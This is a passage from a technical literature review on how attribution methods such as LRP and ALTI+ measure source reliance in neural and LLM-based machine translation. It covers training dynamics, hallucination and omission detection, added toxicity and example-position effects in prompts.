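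Longer training helps reconcile the two findings about entropy. With 20 million pairs, Voita and colleagues observed an additional period in which entropy slowly fell again. The model with 1 million pairs stopped improving before reaching this period. Models with more data may therefore have lower entropy partly because they get further through the same stages of training. But the additional fall was small, so it probably does not explain the whole difference.

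Both summaries also fail to capture some improvement. In the second half of English–Russian training, from 40,000 to 80,000 updates, BLEU rose by only 0.4 and the contributions hardly changed, but Voita and colleagues found that the translations' word order kept moving away from the source's. Word order can affect accuracy. Earlier in training, the model left "configuration" out of its translation of "axis configuration", a phrase that Russian can't express in the English order.

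This second study extends the finding about training to two more languages, but it is only a partial replication because the same team ran it with the same LRP code. It also found that the translations of a recurrent model and a decoder-only model went through similar periods, though this evidence comes from the text those models produced and not from their source contributions.

### Training without translated text

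*An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Tourni and Wijaya, 2023) applies the method to unsupervised translation, where a model learns from separate texts in two languages with no translated sentence pairs. Tourni and Wijaya trained six-layer models to translate between English and either French, Gujarati or Kazakh. They started from models pre-trained on text in each language. Some models then learned only from translated pairs, some only from unpaired text, and some from both.

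A model uses back-translation to learn from unpaired text. It translates a sentence into the other language, then trains to recover the original from its own translation. Tourni and Wijaya combined this with denoising, in which the model restores a sentence from a damaged copy.

Like Voita and colleagues, they found that contributions do not change steadily in one direction during training. For French and Kazakh, the source total dropped at the very beginning. Their models had already learned the target language in pre-training, so learning common words and phrases can't be the only cause of such a drop.

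The models trained only on translated pairs had the lowest source totals for French and Kazakh, and back-translation raised them slightly. Unsupervised models may have higher totals because their translations stay very close to the word order of the source, as Tourni and Wijaya also found for French. Denoising may encourage this, because the damaged input already contains most of the correct output. A higher source total could then come from copying the structure of the source, without capturing its meaning any better.

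For French, they write that the entropy of source contributions is "high" with translated pairs alone, but in the same sentence they describe these contributions as more focused and the model as more confident, which would mean low entropy. They then call the entropy high for back-translation too, where the model needs broader context. The first "high" is therefore probably a slip for "low". The discussion of Gujarati supports this reading, because it describes similar patterns to those for French and calls the entropy "low" with translated pairs alone. Anyone who cites the result should take the direction from the plotted curves instead of from the sentence about French.

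On this reading, back-translation raised both the source total and the entropy for French, as in other cases where the two rise together. This is also evidence against easier text as a general explanation for lower entropy. The model's own translations in the 2021 study were easier and gave lower entropy, but unsupervised training produced output with simple word order and higher entropy.

Tourni and Wijaya's results on the amount of training data conflict with those of the 2021 study by Voita and colleagues. They found high source totals for models trained with less data, which they attribute to a lack of supervision. However, they added translated pairs to pre-trained models, while Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch, so the two experiments are different. Tourni and Wijaya's models had already learned a great deal from pre-training. With only 22,000 translated pairs, their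 English–French model reached a BLEU score of 31, compared with about 42 for 23 million pairs.

The length of training may also matter. Tourni and Wijaya stopped training when quality had not improved for ten passes through the data, and report that source totals stayed stable or fell slightly during training. If the models with little data stopped after fewer updates, that may be why they kept a higher source total. For now, the finding that more data increases reliance on the source should therefore be limited to models trained from scratch.

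For Gujarati, the pattern was reversed. Training on translated pairs raised the source total, and models trained only on unpaired text had the lowest. But these models barely translated, with BLEU scores below 3. In the Gujarati examples that Tourni and Wijaya print, the "English" output is mostly Gujarati text copied from the source.

The low source total is puzzling, because a model that copies its input should rely heavily on the source. Once the model has started to write Gujarati, the prefix may be enough to predict much of what follows. LRP may also work less well on such a model. Either way, these results are little evidence of how a working translation system uses its source, and they do not support Tourni and Wijaya's general conclusion that back-translation increases the influence of the source particularly where data is scarce. The Kazakh results fit that conclusion better, although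 those models were also weak, with BLEU scores between about 1 and 9.

### From English into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ to compare languages within a single model, the 418-million-parameter version of M2M. They chose English, Spanish and French, which each have more than 100 million sentence pairs available, and Zulu and Xhosa, which each have fewer than 1 million. The test sentences came from FLORES-101, a collection of the same texts in 101 languages.

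The source contribution was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Using one model for all directions avoids several problems of the earlier comparisons, because the number of layers, the vocabulary and the length of training are the same.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in Zulu or Xhosa acts like a damaged prefix. The model was trained on little text in these languages, so it may fail to use the source properly. An English prefix doesn't cause this problem, even when the source is in Zulu, because the model was trained on more English. They say this explanation needs further research.

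This explanation fits the 2021 results for random prefixes and the 2021 finding on data. But the structure of the languages could also explain a lower average source contribution. Zulu and Xhosa build long words from many parts, so a shared vocabulary probably splits their words into more tokens than English words. The later tokens of a word depend more on the prefix, as with "Burtone". More tokens also make the prefix longer, and the total source contribution falls as the prefix grows. The average could therefore be lower even if the model used the source equally well for each word.

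Comparing only the first piece of each word, at similar positions in the sentence, would remove much of this effect. Including a language that forms long words but has plenty of training data, such as Finnish or Turkish, would also help. If its source contribution were as low as Zulu's, word structure would be the more likely cause of Zulu's low contribution, whereas a value close to French's would make the lack of data more likely.

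Translation quality could also affect the average. If the model does write unrelated text more often in Zulu, a few very low values could pull down the average even though most sentences have normal values. Showing the distribution over sentences and repeating the comparison with only the good translations would test this.

### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2021 comparisons of prefixes, training methods and data on current translation models. The closest recent work, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), uses AttnLRP to examine how language models produce gender-neutral translations. The source tokens always contributed most to the translation, by so much that the researchers left them out to compare the other parts of the prompt.

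This suggests that the source also strongly influences large language models, at least relative to instructions and examples. The study did not test any of the 2021 findings, because it did not vary the prefix, the training method or the amount of data. AttnLRP also follows different rules from the 2021 method, so even a similar source total would not count as a replication.

The effect of the prefix would be the easiest of the 2021 findings to check on a current model, because the check requires no training. A researcher could give one model several kinds of prefix (references, its own translations, another model's translations and random sentences) and measure the contributions with two attribution methods. Checking the effects of data and training method is harder because it requires a series of models that differ in only one respect.

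## Finding hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination has little or no support in the source, so the source should contribute little while the model generates it. If so, a single number computed from the model could flag bad translations without a reference translation or a second model.

In the paper that introduced ALTI+, Ferrando and colleagues made their German–English model hallucinate by adding the token for unknown words to the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 BLEU and the translation with the altered prefix scored at most 3. In these cases, the source contribution dropped and the model largely ignored the source tokens.

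The result agrees with the low source totals that Voita and colleagues found for random prefixes. It has the same limitation, because the researchers caused the failure through the prefix.

### Natural hallucinations

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) were the first to test source contributions on hallucinations that a model had produced unprompted. They used the 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected, and the model that generated them. For each translation, they averaged the ALTI+ source total over all output tokens. They chose ALTI+ over LRP because it needs less computation.

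Their baseline was sequence log-probability, the average log probability the model gave to the tokens of its own translation. This simple measure of the model's uncertainty had beaten earlier detectors designed for hallucinations. They also tried several external models. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures how similar they are. XNLI estimates whether each text logically follows from the other.

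The main measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected hallucinations against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Suppose a lower source total counts as more suspicious, two hallucinations have totals of 0.30 and 0.44, and three good translations have 0.42, 0.50 and 0.55. The hallucination has the lower total in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 83%.

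Dale and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the hallucinations and measured its precision, the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ source total | 98.7 | 84.9 | 67.4% | 12.5% |
| Sequence log-probability | 93.5 | 83.0 | 31.0% | 13.9% |
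| XNLI | 98.7 | 90.9 | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 91.7 | 70.3% | 25.9% |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 70.2 | 6.0% | 14.2% |

The ALTI+ source total detects fully detached hallucinations about as well as the best external models and much better than log-probability. Catching 90% of the 118 in the data (about 106) would produce about 50 false alarms with ALTI+ and more than 230 with log-probability. For all hallucinations together, ALTI+ is hardly better than log-probability, and LaBSE is clearly best.

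The result for fully detached hallucinations may be less general than it looks, because the sentence about friendly and helpful staff appears 104 times among the hallucinations that Vasileva and Sim took from this dataset. They suspected that the data were synthetic, but a real model wrote these translations and had probably memorised the sentence. If most of the 104 cases count as fully detached, the scores for that category mainly measure how well each method detects that one sentence.

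The translations were also selected from 1.8 million because they looked suspicious, and hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary output. Fifty of the roughly 3,300 other translations were false alarms, a rate of about 1.5%. If that rate held and one translation in 1,000 were fully detached, only about 6% of the flagged translations would be hallucinations. The real figure might be higher, because ordinary output contains fewer difficult cases than this dataset.

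### What the average hides

Dale and colleagues suggest that ALTI+ does worse on partial hallucinations because it averages the source total over all tokens. Suppose supported tokens have a source total of 0.50 and hallucinated tokens 0.30. A 20-token translation averages 0.30 if the model hallucinated every token, but 0.45 if it hallucinated only five. A correct translation with many predictable function words could easily average 0.45 too.

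The scores for strongly detached hallucinations had two peaks. Some scored like fully detached hallucinations, and others like ordinary errors, whose total source contributions were about the same as those of correct translations. Log-probability showed the same pattern. Dale and colleagues do not know what separates the two groups, but suggest it may be the proportion of hallucinated tokens.

The source total can also help replace a bad translation. Dale and colleagues generated 10 alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source total. Three annotators judged the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally produced hallucinations. The hallucination rate fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 whether the alternative was chosen by source total, COMET-QE or LaBSE. The source total did as well as COMET-QE on hallucinations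 but left more errors of other kinds. In an automatic evaluation, choosing by source total also made correct translations slightly worse. A very low source total is a warning sign, but among reasonable translations a higher total does not mean a better translation.

### Hallucinations caused by a damaged source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues got a different result in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, where they altered the source instead of the prefix. They took 50,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs and misspelled some source words, capitalised others or inserted a token at the beginning. They kept the cases where the original translation was reasonable and the new one had almost nothing in common with it, which left 2,200 pairs of a normal translation and a hallucination.

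The source's contribution, measured with LRP, was slightly higher for the hallucinations than for the normal translations, by about 0.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of low source contribution does not hold for hallucinations that a model generates itself. They instead used two measures of how the source's share was distributed.

The first measure, the high-contribution ratio, is the proportion of source tokens whose average contribution exceeds a threshold. Contributions are scaled so that a typical token scores 1. The ratio was about one standard deviation lower for hallucinations, so the model relied on fewer source tokens over the translation as a whole. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference, which makes the effect look somewhat stronger than it is. The influential tokens tended to be at the beginning of the source, even when the misspellings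 and capitals were at random positions.

The second measure is staticity. It divides the output into stretches of k tokens, averages the source contributions within each stretch to get a vector vₘ, and compares neighbouring stretches by cosine similarity:

sₖ = average over m of cos(vₘ, vₘ₊₁)

Staticity is 1 if every step has the same shares. If each step puts 85% on a different one of four source tokens and 5% on each of the others, s₁ is 0.12. Comparing longer stretches reveals loops. If a model alternates the 85% between two source tokens, s₁ is still 0.12, but s₂ is 1 because each pair of steps matches the next. Xu and colleagues used the highest of s₁, s₂ and s₃.

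Staticity was 3.2 standard deviations higher for hallucinations with repetitive output and 2.2 higher for other hallucinations. When computed from attention weights, it was 1.9 standard deviations higher for the repetitive ones but 1.1 lower for the others.

### A small classifier

To see whether these signs also appear in natural hallucinations, Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network with nine inputs and fewer than 400 parameters. The inputs were staticity for several values of k and the average contributions of the first and last few source tokens. They trained it on about 1,000 examples per language pair, which came from altered sources. They tested it on natural translations that human annotators had labelled: TED talks translated into Chinese, and European Union law translated from German into English. About a quarter of the Chinese translations and 45% of the English ones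 were hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| LRP classifier | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| LRP classifier without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| LRP classifier with staticity only | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Same classifier with attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER (sentence similarity) | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R (large language encoder, trained for the task) | 45.6 | 93.3 |
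| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |

Staticity accounts for nearly all of the classifier's AUC. Adding the contributions of the first and last source tokens barely raises it, although it improves the balance of precision and recall for German–English. The classifier was also more consistent across the two language pairs than the much larger XLM-R, which did worse than guessing on the legal texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between XLM-R's training data, mostly news, and the legal test data.

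Xu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that hallucinations have low source contribution, but only for hallucinations caused by altered sources. They did not test it on natural hallucinations, because their classifier does not take the total source contribution as an input.

The classifier can miss a hallucination when the source contains a long span of rare or unfamiliar words. It also gives many false alarms for translations that are incomprehensible but still follow the source phrase by phrase.

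The more realistic test used 10,000 English news sentences. Of the 20 Chinese translations that the classifier ranked as most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations, the same as for XLM-R and slightly better than LASER's 35%. Precision rose when Xu and colleagues set each detector to flag 1% of the sentences and counted only those that two detectors flagged. It was 89% for LRP with LASER and 83% for LRP with XLM-R. These percentages fit 8 correct out of 9 flagged and 10 out of 12, which are small samples. Nobody read all 10,000 translations, so it is unknown how many hallucinations the detectors missed.

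### Results in 18 translation directions

Both studies covered one or two language pairs. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 18 translation directions, all with the 600-million-parameter version of the multilingual model NLLB-200. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words and graded each translation by how much of it these errors affected. A detector's score is the percentage of pairs of differently graded translations that it ranks correctly. With only two grades, this score equals the AUC.

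The table gives a selection of the results; *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists them for every direction. BLASER-QE is an external model trained to predict how similar in meaning human raters would find a source and its translation.

| Direction | ALTI+ source total | Sequence log-probability | BLASER-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 97 | 85 | 87 |
| German to English | 80 | 90 | 97 |
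| English to Russian | 36 | 95 | 89 |
| English to Chinese | 82 | 88 | 78 |
| Chinese to English | 88 | 89 | 87 |
| English to Manipuri | 81 | 68 | 83 |
| Average, 10 high-resource directions | 78 | 88 | 89 |
| Average, 6 low-resource directions | 71 | 70 | 79 |
| Average, Spanish–Yoruba (both directions) | 66 | 60 | 63 |

The source total is a useful signal in most directions, but log-probability is better on average in the high-resource ones. For English to Russian, the source total is worse than guessing. Each direction has fewer than 200 translations, and in some only about 3% contain hallucinations. A few cases can therefore decide the result for a single direction, so the averages are more reliable.

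Spanish–Yoruba, for which the model had no direct training examples, is the only group in which the source total does best, though with a score of only 66.

Detection based on attention weights failed almost completely. The optimal transport method of Guerreiro and colleagues, which had done well on their own German–English data, averaged only 53 for hallucinations. Dale and colleagues found that most heads gave about 75% of their attention to the end-of-sentence token, but removing this token hardly helped.

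The source total did better at finding individual hallucinated words. Huang and colleagues report an average word-level AUC of 78 for ALTI+ and 70 for log-probability. This supports the explanation that averaging hides partial hallucinations. ALTI+ still tends to flag the last piece of a word, because that piece depends heavily on the pieces before it even in a correct translation. Combining ALTI+ with log-probability improved the results further.

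### Why the studies disagree

The cause of the hallucination probably explains much of the disagreement. In an additional experiment, HalOmi weakened the source by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3. The source total then detected hallucinations better than log-probability, scoring 83 against 72, as expected when the detector measures the source's influence. On natural hallucinations, log-probability did better, scoring 79 against 74 for the source total.

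Altering the source may have the opposite effect. An unusual token or misspelling could hold the model's attention on part of the source, so that the total source contribution stays high while the model does not use the rest. This would explain the concentration on a few tokens and the staticity. Staticity also detected natural hallucinations, so some of those may arise in a similar way.

The attribution method could also matter. LRP and ALTI+ measure shares of different quantities, and they discard negative evidence differently. A difference of 0.1 in one direction under LRP could disappear or change sign under ALTI+. Both teams released their translation models and annotated data, so researchers could compute both totals on both datasets.

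The language pair seems less important. ALTI+ detected hallucinations fairly well in both directions between English and Chinese, so Chinese itself doesn't seem to prevent the source total from falling. Results also differ within German to English, where ALTI+ was slightly ahead of log-probability in the 2022 study and 10 points behind it in HalOmi. The model and the choice of sentences, which both changed between these studies, may also explain why the model's own probability was worse than guessing on the legal texts but a strong baseline elsewhere.

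The findings on the spread of source contributions may not conflict at all. Voita and colleagues found high entropy for random prefixes, which means that the contributions at each step were diffuse. Xu and colleagues found concentration, but they averaged over the steps first. One output can have both properties, as this invented example with 10 source tokens shows:

| | Normal translation | Hallucination |
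|---|---|---|
| Shares at each step | 70% on a different token each time, the rest spread evenly | 28% on the first token, 8% on each of the others |
| Average of step entropies | 1.27 | 2.17 |
| Entropy of the average | 2.30 | 2.17 |
| Tokens with average contribution above 0.9 | 100% | 10% |
| Staticity (s₁) | Low | 1 |

At any one step, the hallucination's source contributions are spread more evenly across tokens than the normal translation's, but over the whole output they are more concentrated because the same token contributes most each time. This is an inference from how the measures work. Neither study reports both kinds of measure for the same outputs, and random prefixes are not the same as real hallucinations.

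### Omissions

The source total of a row can't show that the model skipped part of the source. If the German sentence means that Anna is not sleeping and she is reading, a translation of only the first half may still rely on the source as much as it should. In HalOmi, the average source total scored 48 for omissions, which is no better than guessing.

Dale and colleagues therefore read the matrix by column. Their variant, ALTIᵀ, measures how much the model used each source token on average over the whole translation. A low value suggests that the model left something out. ALTIᵀ averaged 77 for detecting omissions, compared with 56 for log-probability, 72 for LaBSE and 74 for BLASER-QE. Its scores ranged from 59 (Spanish to English) to 90 (English to Kashmiri), and averaged 78 for the high-resource directions, 73 for the low-resource ones and 84 for Spanish–Yoruba. It was weak at detecting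 hallucinations, averaging 57.

Part of this success may come from length. If one adds up each source column and averages the sums, the result is

ALTIᵀ = average source total × T / S

where T is the number of output tokens and S the number of source tokens. In the invented matrix for "Anna is not sleeping", the four source columns sum to 3.42, so their average is 0.855. That is also the average source total of 0.684 multiplied by 5/4. The examples in HalOmi fit this formula. For the one-word text "Kemet.", which the model copied unchanged, both measures are 0.69. For a translation that left out the second half of a long English passage, the source total is 0.56 and ALTIᵀ 0.29.

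Translations with omissions are usually too short, so the length ratio T/S alone might detect them nearly as well as ALTIᵀ. Comparing the two would show how much the attribution adds. Unlike the ratio, the individual attribution columns can show which words the model left out.

### Added toxicity

Meta also used ALTI+ to study added toxicity, which means insults or obscenities in a translation whose source contains none. The model may have hallucinated the toxic word or mistranslated a harmless one. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on NLLB-200, uses the source total to distinguish these cases. The source total was 0.35 for "idiots" in a translation from Wolof and 0.20 for another toxic word in a translation from Quechua, which suggests hallucination. It was 0.68 for a mistranslated word and 0.77 for "Nazis" in an accurate translation.

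These examples are hand-picked, and the pattern is much weaker at scale. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used a larger NLLB model to translate about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from templates that describe people by age, disability, religion and similar traits. The average source total was 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words.

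Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a source total below 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among words that translated one of the descriptions, 45.6% of the toxic ones were above this threshold, and they inferred from this that mistranslation causes much of the toxicity. But only 54.8% of the non-toxic words were above it, so nearly half of the harmless words would count as likely hallucinations. The threshold therefore can't be used to tell whether a particular toxic word came from mistranslation or hallucination. It also differs from the threshold of about 50% that Facebook Research suggests for another model, which is further evidence that thresholds don't transfer between models.

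Adding a second sign helped a little. Costa-jussà and colleagues checked whether the translation of each description changed when they replaced only the noun next to it, for example "parent" with "grandparent". Translations with a low source total and an unstable translation of the description made up 11.0% of all translations but 22.3% of the toxic ones. Even in this group, only 0.6% contained a toxic translation of the description. The researchers present the measure as a way to explain toxicity rather than detect it.

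### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Most newer detectors compare the source and the translation without looking inside the model. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) reports that general-purpose language models prompted to judge translations clearly outperform BLASER-QE for high-resource languages. For low-resource languages the improvement is smaller, and they outperform it in five of eight translation directions. Since BLASER-QE also outperformed the source total on average in HalOmi, external detectors now seem the better choice for flagging whole translations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) still uses BLASER-QE to collect hallucinations for training a model to avoid them.

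Word alignment is an alternative that also locates the error. Huang and colleagues' method, OTTAWA, lets words remain unmatched. An unmatched word in the translation suggests a hallucination, and one in the source suggests an omission. On HalOmi, OTTAWA averages 79 for both hallucinations and omissions, against 75 for the ALTI+ source total and 77 for ALTIᵀ. However, it is worse than ALTI+ at finding hallucinations in low-resource languages (67 against 71), and it also scores lower than ALTI+ at word level (70 against 78).

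Vasileva and Sim took the idea for their detector partly from ALTI+. They based it on alignment because their evaluation system has no access to the translation model's attention weights. The detector flags any two or more consecutive words in the translation that match nothing in the source. On 197 Italian translations, 22 of which contained small additions, it found 17 of the additions but raised 59 false alarms. A quality model trained to detect additions raised no false alarms but found only about 18% of the additions. LaBSE was also inadequate for detecting such small changes.

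The task is hard partly because a correct translation can use more words than the source, which caused some of the false alarms. The English "get" became three words in Italian, "avranno a disposizione", and the aligner did not match all three to "get". In other tests, the detector flagged translations that had correctly expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". A contribution matrix might help, because "NSW" should contribute strongly to each word of "New South Wales", but Vasileva and Sim did not test this.

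New datasets also reflect the change from older translation models to large language models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish between detachment from the source and detachment from the instruction. A low source total is relevant mainly to detachment from the source. *HAT* (2026) provides 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages. It tests automatic quality metrics and language models as detectors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses an easier test, in which a language model only has to choose which of two translations contains the hallucination.

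Attribution is still used to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question using supplied documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) applies LRP and encounters the same averaging problem as Dale and colleagues. Linking words depend mostly on the words just before them, and they are so numerous that, in the average, they dilute the documents' contribution to the informative words. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each output token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved documents and the text written so far, and then groups the results by part of speech. A low contribution from the documents to a noun is often a sign of hallucination.

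A translation detector could do the same by averaging the source total over only nouns, names and numbers. If a sentence contained one invented name, the drop in the source total would then be averaged over a few tokens instead of twenty, making it easier to detect. Researchers could test this on HAT's marked passages if they can run the models that produced the translations.

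## Measuring source reliance in large language models

When a large language model translates, its prompt contains the source text and may also contain instructions, example translations and earlier sentences from the document. Attribution gives each of these parts a share of every prediction, so the source's total share depends on the prompt as well as on the model.

### Marking out the source

To measure the source's share, the researcher first has to assign each position in the sequence to a part. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, then compute a part's share of a prediction as

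share(S) = Σ aₜ over the tokens in S / Σ aₜ over all input tokens

where aₜ is the non-negative score of token t and S is the part of interest, such as the source or one earlier sentence. Some tokens don't clearly belong anywhere, including line breaks and labels such as "German:". Leaving them out of the denominator raises every other share.

The causal mask also changes what the vectors at the source positions contain. In an encoder, each position can attend to the whole source, but here it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, including the instructions and examples. In "Anna schläft nicht", the vector at "schläft" can't contain information from "nicht", but it may contain information from an example. A method that stops at the source positions would attribute that information to the source. ALTI and LRP avoid this by tracing contributions back to the input tokens.

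Suppose a model is about to write "sleeping" after "Anna is not", first with an instruction alone and then with several example translations added. The numbers are invented:

| | Instruction only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna" (source) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "schläft" | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| "nicht" | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Source total | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Prefix | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Instruction | 0.20 | 0.08 |
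| Examples | – | 0.60 |
| Entropy of source contributions | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Source / (source + prefix) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The examples account for 60% of the total, and everything else shrinks in proportion. The source total falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but "schläft" still accounts for 80% of it, so the entropy stays the same. The balance between source and prefix, which is the closest equivalent to the source total of an encoder-decoder model, also stays the same.

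Real examples may not reduce all contributions evenly. If one also contained "schläft", it might reduce that source word's contribution in particular, say to 0.06. The source words' shares would then be 20%, 60% and 20%, and the entropy would rise to 0.95. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same prompt for both, and should report the source-to-prefix balance along with the raw total.

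### Five examples in the prompt

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to four 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 is a general-purpose model. Tower is Llama-2 after further training on 20 billion tokens of text, a third of it translated pairs. TowerInstruct is Tower after training on translation instructions. Tower-Mono had the same amount of further training as Tower but no translated pairs.

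Each prompt contained five example translations in random order, followed by the source. The test sentences came from WMT22, an earlier edition of the machine translation conference's shared task. They covered German and Russian to and from English, with more than 1,000 sentences per direction. For each output token, the researchers added up the contributions within each part of the prompt, then averaged these totals over the translation.

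Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In the two models without training on translated pairs, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of the German–English cases, compared with the 20% expected if order didn't matter. The figure was somewhat lower for Tower and TowerInstruct. Reshuffling the examples didn't change this pattern, so the content of particular examples doesn't explain it.

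Training on translated pairs also reduced the examples' overall contribution. Tower-Mono behaved much more like Llama-2 than like Tower, so extra training on multilingual text alone doesn't have this effect. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that Tower has less need to learn the task from the prompt.

Some results match those from encoder-decoder models. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less at the end of the translation. The source total was also higher for translation into English than out of it. These totals are sums over tokens, so part of that difference may arise because a German or Russian sentence usually has more tokens than its English translation.

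In one German–English case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the source. The source contributed about a quarter as much as that example, and its contribution fell throughout the output while the example's rose steeply. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly, with an ordinary pattern of contributions.

A low source total at the start is not enough to identify such a failure. In some correct translations, the source also contributed little at first, because the examples were similar to it, but its contribution later recovered. Over whole translations, a low source total detected Tower's fully detached German–English hallucinations well (an AUC of 97) but was barely better than chance for Llama-2 from English to Russian (52). These tests included only 11 and 23 hallucinations, respectively. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example,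 the type one would expect the source total to detect best.

### Does the position effect belong to the model?

ALTI multiplies contributions through masked layers, and this can itself favour early tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for an extreme case, in which every position attends equally to everything before it and there are no residual connections. After H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 is the start of the prompt and 1 the end) is

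ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, the first fifth of the prompt has 20% of the influence. With two layers it has 52%, and with three 78%, although no layer gives extra weight to early tokens. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers. Its residual connections counteract the effect, but a stepwise decline in influence from the first example to the last is roughly what one would expect even if the model made no use of the examples' content.

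Real models favour early tokens to some extent. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* compares the multiplied attention matrices with the gradients of ten language models on ordinary text. The gradients, which are computed without multiplying attention matrices, were often highest at the beginning and end of the input. Multiplying the attention matrices alone put far too much influence at the start. To match the gradients, the influence would have had to move by an average of 62% of the input's length. Treating the residual connection as a fixed half of each layer only reduced this distance to 60%, but using its measured strength reduced it to 9%.

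ALTI also measures this strength, but the comparison did not test ALTI itself or use translation prompts.

In the first of two changes to the prompt, Zaranis and colleagues put a task description before the examples ("Translate the following text from" one language to another). It contributed very little, and the staircase remained. They conclude that the effect depends on the kind of content and not just on absolute position. The description's length may also explain its low contribution, because they added up the contributions of all tokens in each part and the description is only one short line. Llama-2 also normally places a start marker before the prompt, and this marker would receive any influence that accumulates on the first token. Comparing contributions per token would help to separate these explanations.

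In the second test, the researchers replaced the last example with the test sentence and its translation, so that the model only had to copy the answer. This greatly weakened the position effect in Tower and TowerInstruct. In Llama-2 and Tower-Mono, the first example still contributed the most far more often than chance, but the ranking of the others became almost random. The researchers suggest that the first example also indicates which languages and format to use.

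The second test shows that ALTI can detect a change in content when positions stay the same. The difference between Llama-2 and Tower is also hard to attribute to the method, since the two models have the same design and depth. Some of the position effect therefore probably comes from the models. How much is unclear, especially for the first example, where the model's need for information about the task and the method's bias would produce the same result.

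Position may also explain why, in the paper's results, the source side of each example contributed more than its translation, since the source side always comes first. From English to German, contributions decreased in the exact order of the prompt, from the first example's source to its translation, then the second example's source, and so on. From German to English, every source side contributed more than every translation, which position alone can't explain. The greater length of the German text could account for some of that.

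Evidence from other methods is mixed. Mohammed and Niculae cite an experiment by Raunak and colleagues in which damaging the translations in the examples hurt the output more than damaging the source texts. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* applied AttnLRP to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and found that the translations in the third and fourth of four examples were among the most influential parts of the prompt. But those two were always the examples of gender-neutral translation, the task being studied, so their content could have mattered more than their position.

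*Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of translation with document context, describes a study by Sia and Duh that used the five previous sentences and their translations as examples. Shuffling the examples did not affect output quality. This doesn't refute the staircase, because an example can influence the probabilities without changing the quality of the translation. A more direct test would move each example through all five positions and measure how much deleting it changes the output probabilities. If deletion had the same effect at every position, the staircase would mostly come from ALTI.

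### Memory

Zaranis and colleagues left out every case in which the prompt and translation together exceeded 400 tokens, because ALTI needs so much memory. Llama-2 7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so the parts for every pair of 400 positions come to about 655 million numbers per layer, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The mask removes about half of them, but a document of 4,000 tokens would still need 100 times as much memory. Processing the pairs in batches and keeping only the scores uses less memory but takes longer.

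The researchers used three graphics cards (NVIDIA RTX A6000) and did not test larger models. With five examples in the prompt, the 400-token limit leaves an average of about 33 tokens per text, so the results apply to fairly short sentences.

AttnLRP avoids storing a vector for every pair. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* added up the logits of all the tokens being explained and computed one gradient for the sum. This made it practical to study a model ten times as large, with a longer prompt. But a single set of scores for the whole translation can't show how the source total or the entropy changes from one output token to the next.

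### Context from the rest of the document

The translation of a sentence may depend on text outside it. For example, the correct German translation of "it" depends on the grammatical gender of the noun the pronoun refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. A low contribution from the current source sentence could then be appropriate.

Mohammed and Niculae measured how much language models used the nouns that ambiguous pronouns refer to. In each of 2,000 test cases, they gave the models two earlier sentences with their translations, along with the correct translation up to the pronoun. They then used deletion and ALTI-Logit to measure the shares contributed by the relevant noun and by the whole context. ALTI-Logit traces the logit of a particular word, so unlike plain ALTI, it can distinguish between candidate words.

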